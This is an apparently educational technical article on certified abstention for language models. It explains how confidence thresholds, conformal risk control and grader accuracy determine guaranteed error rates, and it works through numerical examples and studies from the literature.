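# Selective generation and abstention with certified error rates for language models

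## What certified abstention is

Certified abstention is a method that replaces some of a language model's answers with "I don't know" to keep the error rate, meaning the share of wrong answers among those still returned, below a level the user picks. This limit is a statistical guarantee that holds regardless of how the model works internally. Some questions go unanswered as a result, including some that the model would have answered correctly.

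Certified abstention does not retrain the language model, which may be available only through a commercial interface that shows just its text. A confidence signal gives each question and answer a number, which is higher for answers that look more trustworthy. One candidate is the probability that the model assigns to its own words. The system returns the answer when the number reaches a threshold, λ, and abstains otherwise. To set λ, the developer needs a calibration set of held-out questions on which a grader (a person or a program) has already marked the model's answers right or wrong.

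In symbols, write G(x) for the model's answer to question x and s(x) for its confidence. The system returns G(x) if s(x) ≥ λ and "I don't know" if not. Two quantities describe how well it does:

- coverage = P( s(x) ≥ λ ), the share of all questions that the system answers
- selective error rate = P( G(x) is wrong | s(x) ≥ λ ), the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the system returned it

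The developer chooses a target selective error rate α and a failure probability δ. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, state the guarantee for generated text as P( selective error rate ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ, where the probability is over random draws of the calibration set. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, at most one calibration set in ten would give a threshold whose true selective error rate exceeds 5%. Among the rules that satisfy this guarantee, the best one answers the most questions.

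### Prompts, probabilities and certified rates

The easiest way to make a model abstain is to ask it to. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, then asked them questions from PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure facts. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% and got about a third wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 0.2%, too few to be useful. The same instruction produced three very different error rates, and a user who needed a rate of 10% had no obvious way to reach it. Announcing a scoring scheme in the prompt helped the models considerably in choosing which questions to leave unanswered, but it gave poor control over the error rate. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer a hundredfold, GPT-5 mini's error rate among returned answers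 stayed near 42%. To get a guarantee, they had to add a separate rule for accepting answers based on the model's reported confidence.

Training a model to abstain has the same limitation. It may well make the model better at choosing when to abstain, but it does not by itself bound the resulting error rate. A model trained this way can still serve as the fixed model in a certified system.

Calibration is a separate property, and using a "calibration set" does not guarantee it. A confidence signal is perfectly calibrated if, for every t, exactly a fraction t of the answers with confidence t are right. With such a signal, the user could return only answers with confidence of at least 1 − α, and the selective error rate would not exceed α. Lee and colleagues give perfect calibration as a sufficient condition for controlling the error rate at any level. Real signals are far from perfectly calibrated.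 In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) measured open-weight models on eight datasets and found average confidence between 74% and 97%, while actual error ranged from 3% on a data-extraction task to 80% on open-domain questions. The models were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Abstention rules without a certificate missed the user's target in 7.5% to 12.5% of the settings Kotte tried.

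Abstention needs a confidence signal that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The confidence values themselves can be inaccurate as long as the ranking is good, because a certified system calculates its error rate by counting graded mistakes above the threshold.

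The certificate covers the returned answers as a group. Individual answers may still be wrong, and the user cannot tell from the bound which ones are.

### Ten questions, sorted

Suppose a developer has a model's graded answers to ten questions and sorts them from most to least confident. Each row of this invented example shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the system returns that answer and all those above it.

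| Rank | Confidence | Grade | Coverage | Wrong among returned | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.74 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.69 | wrong | 70% | 2 of 7 | 29% |
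| 8 | 0.55 | right | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

On these ten questions, a user who accepts an error rate of up to 20% would do best with λ = 0.74, at which the model answers six of them. Raising the threshold can also increase the error rate. Moving λ from 0.74 to 0.88 raises the selective error rate from 17% to 25%, because it removes two right answers but keeps the wrong one at rank 4.

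Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, where "risk" means the selective error rate. The curve stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% when the confident mistake at rank 4 is included, falls to 17% at 60% coverage, jumps again, and ends at 40% at full coverage. That end point is the base error rate μ, the model's error rate when it answers everything, and it is the same for every confidence signal. The rest of the curve depends on the order of the rows. The signal in the table is overconfident, with an average confidence of 72% against an accuracy of 60%, but halving every confidence value would not change the curve. The threshold for six answers would become 0.37.

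Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Here the area is close to the average of the ten selective error rates, about 0.19. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the area as the expected selective error rate when coverage is picked uniformly at random. A smaller area is better. A perfect ordering of the same ten answers, with all six right ones first, would score 0.11, and a random ordering would score 0.40 on average.

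The area is useful for comparing signals on one model, but it can mislead a user with a fixed target because it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels the user would never choose. For example, a second signal might rank four right answers first, then two wrong, two right and two wrong. Its area is 0.18, slightly better than in the table, but at a target of 20% it can answer only five questions, while the first signal answered six. The area also rises with μ, so a smaller area may just reflect a more accurate model.

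### From character readers to language models

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and sought the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and derives a general relation between the two rates. Under this rule, known as Chow's rule, a system that has the true probabilities should reject a case whenever the probability of an error on it exceeds a fixed cut-off.

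Suppose a mistake has a known loss of 1 and an abstention has a known loss of c. Let r(x) be the true probability that the answer to x is wrong. Answering x then has an expected loss of r(x), so the system should answer when r(x) < c and abstain when r(x) > c. When r(x) = c, either choice is equally good.

Most users cannot assign a numerical penalty to an abstention but can name an error rate they would tolerate. They therefore need to maximise coverage while keeping the selective error rate at or below α. The reverse problem is to fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the first problem bounded improvement and the second bounded abstention. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on r(x) and a random choice for cases exactly at the threshold.

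Each answered question with r(x) below α leaves some slack, and each one above α uses some up. The total slack must not fall below zero, so a system answers the most questions by using the slack on those with the smallest excess over α. Suppose α = 10% and three equally large groups of questions have error probabilities of 2%, 14% and 30%. The first group leaves 8 points of slack and the second uses 4. The remaining 4 points are enough to answer a fifth of the third group, where each question uses 20 points. The system then answers 73% of all questions with a selective error rate of exactly 10%, but its cut-off is 30%, well above the target. A rule that is optimal for the group as a whole will return some answers that are much less reliable than α suggests, because the safer ones offset them.

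Chow's rule needs the true r(x), which is unknown in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. However, Franc and colleagues show that any score that sorts cases in the same order as r(x) is enough to build the optimal rule, so errors that preserve the order do no harm if the cut-off is set on the score's own scale.

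El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked what a learner can achieve when the data distribution is unknown. They worked mostly in an idealised setting where some classifier in the family under study makes no mistakes, and they focused on guaranteeing zero errors. The best strategy for that goal is to answer only where all classifiers in the family that fit the training data agree. For a finite family, the share of inputs left unanswered shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, which separate classes by a flat boundary, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input, even though a perfect classifier exists.

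Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the idealisation and took the classifier as given, including its mistakes. Their procedure takes a trained network, any function that ranks its predictions, a target error rate and an allowed probability of failure. It then uses a labelled sample to find a threshold that carries the guarantee stated at the start of this section. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was about 93.5% accurate. With a target of 1% error and roughly 5,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold, the system answered 79% of a separate test set and erred on 0.92% of those answers. On the much larger ImageNet, they guaranteed at most 2% error with probability 99.9% at almost 60% coverage, counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.

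Their experiments also compared two confidence signals on ImageNet. One was the network's largest output score. The other, which takes more computation, was the variation in the network's output when parts of it switch off at random. Counting only the network's first guess, the error at 60% coverage was 10% with the largest score and more than 20% with the variation. The theorem covers both signals, but with a worse signal the network has to answer less often to meet the target error rate, or cannot meet it at all.

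Extending this to generated text required a different way of grading answers, because an image has one correct label but a question can be answered correctly in many wordings. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer marks good answers as wrong, so the system abstains far more than it needs to. Lee and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, instead graded answers by textual entailment, meaning whether the reference answer follows from the generated one. The simpler of their two methods directly modifies the 2017 procedure, because once each answer is graded right or wrong, the statistics no longer depend on whether the model produced a label or a paragraph. In 2023 and 2024, other groups developed related guarantees for sets of sampled answers, or for long answers with the doubtful claims removed.

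### What the guarantee assumes

Calibration questions support a guarantee about a new question only if they are suitably related to it. The standard condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally probable. If a help desk shuffles its log and grades the first nine questions, the tenth is equally likely to have the lowest confidence of the ten, the highest or any rank between, so each rank has a one in ten chance, ignoring ties. This reasoning would fail if the nine graded questions came from January and the tenth arrived after a product launch in March.

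Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws can be dependent. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. The high-probability guarantees of Geifman and El-Yaniv, Lee and colleagues, and Kotte assume independence, the stronger condition.

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution: how hard the questions are, how the confidence values are spread, or how confidence relates to error. Suppose the model's true base error rate is 40%, and the confidence signal in the ten-question example is replaced with a random number. Every threshold then returns answers with a 40% error rate. No threshold meets a target of 20%, so a valid procedure will refuse to answer any question with probability at least 1 − δ. A useless signal therefore reduces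 coverage without breaking the guarantee. The method still assumes that the questions are exchangeable or independent and that the grades mean what the user thinks they mean.

A "finite-sample" guarantee holds for the number of graded questions actually available, whereas many classical statistical results become exact only as the sample grows without limit. In the table, the system returned six answers at λ = 0.74 and one was wrong, an observed error rate of 17%. But if the true error rate above that threshold were 40%, six answers would still contain at most one mistake about 23% of the time. A certifying procedure therefore has to add a margin to the observed rate, which is large for six answers and shrinks as the number of answers grows. The margin must also account for the developer having looked at ten thresholds and picked the most attractive.

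## Choosing which error rate to guarantee

Before setting a threshold, a developer has to choose which error rate to bound. Papers on abstention bound at least four different quantities, often under similar names, and a 5% limit on one can allow a rate of 25% on another. Write R for the number of answers that the system returns from a batch of questions, V for the number of those that are wrong, and C(x) for a set of candidate answers to question x. The four quantities are:

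- joint error rate = P( s(x) ≥ λ and G(x) is wrong ), the chance that the system answers a question and gets it wrong
- selective error rate = P( G(x) is wrong | s(x) ≥ λ ), the chance that a returned answer is wrong
- false discovery rate (FDR) = E[ V / max(R, 1) ], the expected share of wrong answers among those returned from a batch, counted as zero when there are none
- set miss rate = P( C(x) contains no correct answer )

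### Joint and selective error rates

The joint and selective error rates divide the same number of wrong answers by different totals. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 50 of those wrong. Its joint error rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, and its selective error rate is 50/200, or 25%. For the operator, one question in twenty leads to a wrong answer, but a user who has just received an answer faces a one in four chance that it is wrong.

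The joint error rate equals the selective error rate multiplied by coverage, so the two are close when the system answers nearly everything. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) bounds the joint error rate, which it calls the "confident-error rate". On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, its system abstained on fewer than 5% of problems and was right on 90.1% of the rest. The selective error rate was therefore 9.9% and the joint error rate between 9.4% and 9.9%, just under the 10% limit. If the system answered only a fifth of the questions on a harder task, the same limit would allow half of its answers to be wrong.

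The name or description of an error rate can be misleading about its denominator. The "hallucination risk" in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) is the joint error rate, because its formula averages over all questions, including those the system leaves unanswered. However, the paper describes it as the expected proportion of hallucinations in the responses, which sounds like the selective error rate.

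A system can meet a joint target even if its confidence signal is useless. If the confidence values are random and the base error rate is 40%, a system that answers one question in eight has a joint error rate of 40% × 12.5% = 5%, but 40% of its answers are wrong. A system can always meet a joint target by answering nothing, so meeting one is weak evidence that the returned answers are good.

A joint limit makes sense when the total number of mistakes matters more than the reliability of each answer. A help desk that receives 10,000 questions a day and has a joint error rate of 5% can expect about 500 wrong answers a day, whether it answers 1,000 questions or all of them.

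### How Conformal Abstention sets the threshold

The joint error rate is also easier to control, because it can only fall or stay the same as the threshold λ rises. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never adds mistakes. In the ten-question example, moving λ from 0.74 to 0.88 raised the selective error rate but left the joint error rate at 10%.

This property lets a developer use conformal risk control, a general method for bounding an expected loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved that the method works for any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. It also showed that if the loss can increase, the same rule may miss its target by almost any amount.

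Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied the method to language models and called the result conformal abstention. In their experiments, Gemini Pro gave one main answer to each question and ten further sampled answers, and the confidence signal measured how many of the ten agreed with the main one. The threshold then comes from three steps:

1. For each calibration question, set the loss to 1 if the system answers at threshold λ and the answer is wrong. Set it to 0 if the answer is right or the system abstains.
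2. Average the loss over the n calibration questions. Call the result L(λ).
3. Choose the smallest λ for which n/(n+1) · L(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α. If no λ qualifies, abstain on everything.

The smallest qualifying threshold gives the fewest abstentions. Since n · L(λ) is the number of calibration questions the system answers wrongly, the condition in step 3 limits that number to α(n+1) − 1. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. The developer can sort the questions from most to least confident, go down the list and stop just before the fiftieth wrong answer. With 99 calibration questions, the limit is four wrong answers. With fewer than 19, the system cannot answer any questions, because the term 1/(n+1) alone is above 5%.

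That extra term counts the new question as if the system had already answered it wrongly. At the developer's threshold, the system makes at most 49 mistakes on the 999 calibration questions and at most one on the new question, so at most 50 on all 1,000. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,000 questions is equally likely to be the new one, which suggests that the chance of a mistake on it is at most 50/1,000, or 5%.

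This argument has a gap, because the developer chose the threshold by looking at 999 of the questions and not at the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues close the gap with a second threshold, the smallest one that leaves at most 50 mistakes among all 1,000 questions. This reference threshold doesn't depend on which question is new, so it gives at most a 5% chance of a mistake on the new question. The developer's threshold also leaves at most 50 mistakes among the 1,000, so it must be at least as high as the reference. Raising the threshold cannot add mistakes, so the 5% limit holds for the developer's threshold too. This last step would fail for the selective error rate, which can increase when the threshold is raised.

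The rule keeps the expected loss close to the target α. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, for independent questions and confidence values without ties, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n+1), which is 4.8% in the example. This bound assumes a base error rate well above α, since otherwise the system could answer every question.

### Averages and single calibration sets

The 5% in this guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new questions. If λ̂ is the threshold the rule picks and J(λ̂) is the true joint error rate at that threshold, the guarantee is E[ J(λ̂) ] ≤ α. If a developer drew many calibration sets and set a threshold from each, the resulting joint error rates would average at most 5%. Most developers have only one calibration set, and the threshold set from it may have a joint error rate above 5%.

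In the example with 999 calibration questions, J(λ̂) follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution if the questions are independent, the confidence values have no ties and the base error rate is well above 5%. Its mean is exactly 5%, but about 48% of calibration sets give a joint error rate above 5%, and nine in ten give a rate between 3.9% and 6.2%. With 99 calibration questions, the mean is still 5%, but one calibration set in twenty gives a rate above 9%.

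Angelopoulos and colleagues saw a similar spread on real data. They used 1,000 medical images to calibrate a system that marks gut polyps, limiting the expected share of polyp pixels it missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A split one standard deviation above the average missed about 11%. Some of this variation came from the finite test sets.

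The alternative is a high-probability guarantee, P( J(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ, like the one for the selective error rate. It limits how often a calibration set gives a threshold that is too low. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that an average guarantee can be formally correct but offer limited reassurance to a practitioner who must rely on one calibration set.

This stronger guarantee reduces coverage. With 999 calibration questions, α = 5% and δ = 10%, an exact binomial calculation allows 40 wrong answers among them, compared with 49 for the average guarantee. A cruder calculation with Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or about 3.4 percentage points, to the observed joint error rate and allows only 16 wrong answers. The choice of bound can therefore matter more than the choice between the two kinds of guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared the average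 rule with several high-probability bounds. With a large enough calibration set, they found little difference between the average rule and the bounds designed for right-or-wrong losses.

A high-probability guarantee derived from the average one has a much looser limit. Markov's inequality shows only that the joint error rate stays below α/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, that limit is 50%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues lower it to e·α, or about 13.6%, by splitting the calibration set into about ln(1/δ) parts, setting a threshold on each and keeping the strictest. They left this version out of their experiments because bringing the limit back down to α would mean calibrating at α/e, which leads to a very high abstention rate.

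The selective error rate also has an average version. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, define it as the expected number of wrong answers returned divided by the expected number of answers returned, with both averaged over calibration sets. Calibration sets that lead to higher coverage therefore carry more weight. Suppose half of all calibration sets give 60% coverage with a 3% error rate, and the other half give 10% coverage with a 17% error rate. The pooled rate is (1.8 + 1.7)/(60 + 10) = 5%, so the system meets a 5% target on average. But a developer whose calibration set came from the second half would have a system with a 17% error rate. Wang and colleagues state that their quantity does not condition on each realised threshold.

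The high-probability guarantee is better for a team that calibrates one system once and then uses the threshold for months. An average guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many systems or recalibrates often with new questions, because the high and low error rates can then offset each other.

The high-probability guarantee has its own weakness, because it counts a system that abstains on everything as a success. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows that, as a result, if the procedure finds a usable threshold for a fraction p of calibration sets, the chance that such a threshold has an error rate above the target can be as high as δ/p. With δ = 10% and p = 50%, that is 20%. With the same δ and p at or below 10%, every threshold the procedure issues could have an error rate above the target without violating the guarantee.

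Balaji simulated this with confidence scores whose true error rates were known. In one setting, with 78 calibration problems, a base error rate of 22% and a target of half that, the procedure found a threshold in only 0.4% of 20,000 runs, and 69% of those thresholds had true error rates above the target. In an easier setting, it found a threshold in 56% of runs, and only 0.3% of those had error rates above the target. The excess was usually small, typically 4% to 12% of the target. A developer should still check how often the procedure would find a threshold before relying on δ.

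### Batches and sets of answers

Some systems collect a batch of questions before deciding which answers to release. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) gives the example of X-ray reports written by a model, where doctors receive only those that pass the selection. The paper's method keeps the FDR at or below α, but the FDR is an average over batches, so the share of wrong reports in a single batch can be higher than α.

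With a batch of one question, the FDR is the joint error rate. R is then either 0 or 1, and V / max(R, 1) equals 1 if the system returns a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. Its expected value is therefore the probability that the system answers and is wrong. The calibration rules are also the same. For a single new answer, Gui and colleagues count the wrong calibration answers whose confidence is at least as high, add one, divide by n+1 and accept the new answer if the result is at most α. With n = 999 and α = 5%, they accept it if that count is at most 49, as in Conformal Abstention.

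The FDR approaches the selective error rate as batches get larger. For a fixed threshold and independent questions, the FDR equals the selective error rate multiplied by the probability that the system returns at least one answer from the batch. The system in the 1,000-question example had 20% coverage and a selective error rate of 25%, so its FDR would be 5% for single questions, 17% for batches of five, 22% for batches of ten and almost 25% for batches of twenty. These figures are only an illustration, because the batch procedure uses the batch to set its threshold. But they show why a developer who runs a batch method on one question at a time, with α = 5%, cannot tell users that 95% of the answers they see are right.

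The difference can persist in large batches if the system often returns nothing. If a model is wrong on every question and the system returns answers from only 5% of batches, its FDR is 5% and its selective error rate is 100%. Gui and colleagues note that Benjamini and Hochberg, the statisticians who proposed the FDR, preferred it partly because no method can control the selective error rate when every answer is wrong.

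The set miss rate applies to systems that return several candidate answers. A 5% limit means that, on average, at least 95% of sets contain a correct answer, but the user still has to find it. Gui and colleagues applied an earlier method for building such sets to TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. For a question about a name in a film, the set contained the right answer, "chicken ranch", and three variants of a wrong one, "miss mona's". More than 40% of the sets had at least four distinct answers. A user also can't keep only the sets with a single answer and assume that 95% of those are right, because the limit applies to all sets together.

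### Matching the guarantee to the use

In the table, a guarantee "on average" is averaged over calibration sets, and a guarantee "with probability 1 − δ" holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets.

| Guarantee | What the user may conclude | Fitting use |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate ≤ α on average | At most a share α of all questions lead to a wrong answer, averaged over many calibrations | Limiting total mistakes across many systems or frequent recalibrations |
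| Joint error rate ≤ α with probability 1 − δ | At most a share α of all questions lead to a wrong answer, unless the calibration set was unlucky | Limiting total mistakes in a single deployment |
| Selective error rate ≤ α on average | At most a share α of returned answers are wrong, pooled over many calibrations | Judging the answers of many deployments together |
| Selective error rate ≤ α with probability 1 − δ | At most a share α of returned answers are wrong, unless the calibration set was unlucky | A single deployment whose users act on the answers they receive |
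| FDR ≤ α | The share of wrong answers among those selected averages at most α over batches, with empty batches counted as zero | Releasing answers in large batches |
| Set miss rate ≤ α | At most a share α of sets contain no correct answer, averaged over many calibrations | Giving a shortlist to a person or program that can check each candidate |

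## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

A certified system sets its threshold by counting mistakes on the calibration set, and the grader decides which answers are mistakes. The guarantee therefore limits how often the grader would mark a returned answer wrong. If the grader passed every answer, the system would answer every question with a certified error rate close to zero, and the certificate would be worthless even though the statistics were sound.

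A grader can be too lenient and accept a wrong answer, which makes the system look safer than it is, or too strict and reject a right answer, which leads to needless abstention.

### Common graders and their mistakes

Question-answering benchmarks usually have one or more reference answers per question, and the simplest graders compare the words of an answer with those of a reference. Exact match requires the same text, apart from details such as capital letters. Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. Token F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE-L is a similar score based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and graders commonly count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3.

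Other graders judge meaning. An entailment grader passes an answer if the reference follows from it. A language-model grader reads the question, the answer and usually the references, then gives a verdict. Human annotators can do the same or look up the facts themselves. Each of these methods gets some answers wrong:

| Grader | Question | Reference | Answer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Who plays Draco Malfoy? | Thomas Andrew Felton | Tom Felton | Fails a right answer |
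| Token F1 of at least 0.5 | What is the capital of France? | Paris | The capital city of France is Paris | Fails a right answer (F1 = 0.25) |
| Word recall of at least 0.5 | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney, not Canberra | Passes a wrong answer (recall = 1) |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Who was US president in 1990? | George H. W. Bush | George W. Bush | Passes a wrong answer (ROUGE-L = 0.86) |
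| Entailment | Name a European capital | Paris | London | Fails a right answer |
| Language model with references | Who has scored the most points in the NBA? | Kareem Abdul-Jabbar (true until 2023) | LeBron James | Fails a right answer |
| Human label for entailment | When did the Benjamin Button film come out? | December 25, 2008 | 2008 | Passes an answer that does not entail the reference |

The last row comes from Lee and colleagues' data, where the standard for correctness is entailment. A year does not entail an exact date, yet their example marks the answer as correct. Most users would probably agree with the label, which suggests that annotators need a written standard for such cases.

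In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured both kinds of error on short answers to trivia and search questions. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers, and a third settled the 44 on which they disagreed. The table compares several graders, including Feng and colleagues' own grader, FactForm, with the final labels. For graders that give partial scores, the figures are averages of those scores.

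| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Token F1 | 7% | 67% |
| Reference text appears in the answer | 6% | 28% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 40% | 15% |
| Language model with references, right-or-wrong verdict | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

Many of the strict errors, in which a correct answer is marked as incorrect, occur because the references are incomplete. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the original dataset marks as incorrect are factually right, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. A language model that grades answers using only the references is limited by the same gaps.

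Other recent studies mostly report how often a language-model grader agrees with people. Agreement was 98% to 100% on three types of factual question in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), and 92.8% on 3,313 items from list-style answers in *ListQA* (2026). *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reported grader accuracy of 92% on short answers and 94% on long ones. These figures combine lenient and strict errors, which have opposite effects on a certificate. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) separates them for legal questions. Its grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but it failed 15% of the right answers and passed only about 3% of the wrong ones. A developer could use that grader with little risk to the certificate, but the model would abstain much more often.

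### From the graded error rate to the true one

Every wrong answer is either passed or failed by the grader, and every answer the grader fails is either wrong or right. As shares of the returned answers, this gives two equations:

- true error rate = wrong answers passed + wrong answers failed
- graded error rate = wrong answers failed + right answers failed

Subtracting one from the other removes the wrong answers that the grader failed and leaves an identity:

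true error rate = wrong answers passed − right answers failed + all answers failed by the grader

Suppose a system returns 1,000 answers and the grader fails 90 of them, but 50 of those 90 are right. The grader also passes 20 wrong answers. The system has then given 40 + 20 = 60 wrong answers, so its true error rate is 6%, while the rate based on the grader's marks is 9%.

Suppose a developer has certified a graded error rate of at most 5%, and wrong answers passed by the grader make up 3% of returned answers. The true error rate can be as high as 8%, but only if the grader never fails a right answer. If right answers failed by the grader make up 2% of returned answers, the true rate is at most 6%. A developer who knows only the 3% figure and wants a true rate of at most 5% has to calibrate to a graded rate of 2%.

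The 3% has to be a share of returned answers. A grader that passes 3% of *wrong* answers has a much smaller effect. If 6% of returned answers are wrong, the ones it passes make up only about 0.2% of returned answers. But a figure measured over all questions can understate the effect. If wrong answers passed by the grader make up 3% of all answers, and the system returns only half of all answers, they could make up 6% of the returned ones.

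The developer also has to estimate from a sample what share of the returned answers the grader passed are wrong. If people check 200 of these answers and find six wrong, the observed share is 3%, but the 95% upper limit is nearly 6%. The certified 5% error limit then rises to about 11%. If they find none wrong, the upper limit on that share is 1.5%.

A grader that marks some right answers wrong doesn't invalidate the certificate, but it can make a low error rate impossible to certify. If the grader fails 20% of right answers regardless of the model's confidence in them, even a perfect model has a graded error rate of 20%, and no confidence threshold can bring it down to 5%.

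Exact-match labels can also lead a developer to choose a worse confidence rule. Feng and colleagues used them to choose between a model's stated confidence and rescaled versions of it. On 141 new answers, the chosen rules did better than the stated confidence when judged by exact match, but worse when judged by human labels. At a fixed threshold of 0.8, they accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on other questions found a much smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance. A certified system would set its own threshold instead of using 0.8, but it would set it using the same faulty labels.

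### Selective Generation

Lee and colleagues give a guarantee that accounts for the grader's errors. Their method, Selective Generation, limits the selective error rate, which the paper calls a false discovery rate. It counts an answer as wrong if it does not entail the reference, so an answer can be more detailed than the reference but not vaguer. If the reference is "Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy", then "Tom Felton, a British actor, plays Draco Malfoy" passes and "a British actor" fails.

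In the supervised version, people label whether each calibration answer entails the reference. For each threshold λ it tries, the procedure counts the failed answers above λ and uses a binomial bound to turn that count into an upper limit on the true failure rate. It then looks for the lowest λ whose limit is at most α. The drawback is the amount of labeling, because people must label a new set of answers for each new model.

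The semi-supervised version adds questions that have a reference answer but no human verdict on the model's answer. An existing entailment model grades these. Its score is 1 minus the probability that the answer contradicts the reference, so an answer that neither supports nor contradicts the reference can still score well. The human labels serve to keep this leniency under control. For each candidate λ, the method works as follows:

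1. Take the human-labelled answers above λ and choose a cut-off on the entailment score. With high probability, wrong answers that score above the cut-off must make up at most a share ε of the returned answers. Raising the cut-off can only fail more answers, so this share never increases, and a conformal method can find a suitable cut-off.
2. Apply the cut-off to the unlabelled answers above λ. An answer that reaches it belongs to the "conformal entailment set" of its reference and gets the pseudo-label "right". All others get "wrong".
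3. Bound each part of the identity. Wrong answers passed are at most ε by the choice of cut-off. The human-labelled answers give a lower limit on right answers failed, and the unlabelled answers give an upper limit on all answers failed.

Suppose ε is 2%, at least 3% of answers are right but failed, and at most 12% of all answers are failed. The true error rate is then at most 2 − 3 + 12 = 11%. Each of the three limits has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up to part of δ.

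A larger ε permits a lower cut-off, so fewer answers fail, but the best value is not obvious in advance. Lee and colleagues try five values, divide the allowed failure probability among them, and keep the one with the lowest total. They then combine the result with the ordinary supervised bound, weighting each by the shares of labelled and unlabelled answers. If no threshold reaches α, the method reports the lowest bound it found, and the user must decide whether it is good enough. The proof also requires the developer to choose at random which answers people label, so labelling only the easy ones would invalidate it.

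Lee and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people typed into Google. They labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B by hand, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. The target was a selective error rate of at most 25% with a failure probability of 2%. With 10,000 additional unlabelled answers, the semi-supervised version answered 73% of questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 32% with Alpaca-7B. Its error rates on the test questions were 16% and 7%. Both are far below 25%, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that their bound may be too loose, and a tighter bound could have allowed more answers.

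Over 100 random splits of the GPT-3.5-Turbo data, the procedure never certified the 25% target with exact-match labels, while the supervised entailment version certified it every time. When the exact-match procedure failed, it fell back on the threshold with the lowest bound and answered 53% to 55% of questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 16% to 26% with Alpaca-7B, depending on the confidence signal. By human labels, only 9% to 13% of the answers returned from GPT-3.5-Turbo were wrong, well below the 25% target that the procedure had failed to certify.

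Pseudo-labels helped less. The semi-supervised version used a quarter fewer human labels than the supervised one and reached about the same coverage as the supervised version's average over two confidence signals (75% and 30% for the two models). With the better signal alone, the supervised version answered 86% of questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These results come from old models, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to what current ones could achieve. Exact match is still a problem with much newer models, though. In the study by Feng and colleagues, it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B.

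### Calibrating a similarity threshold

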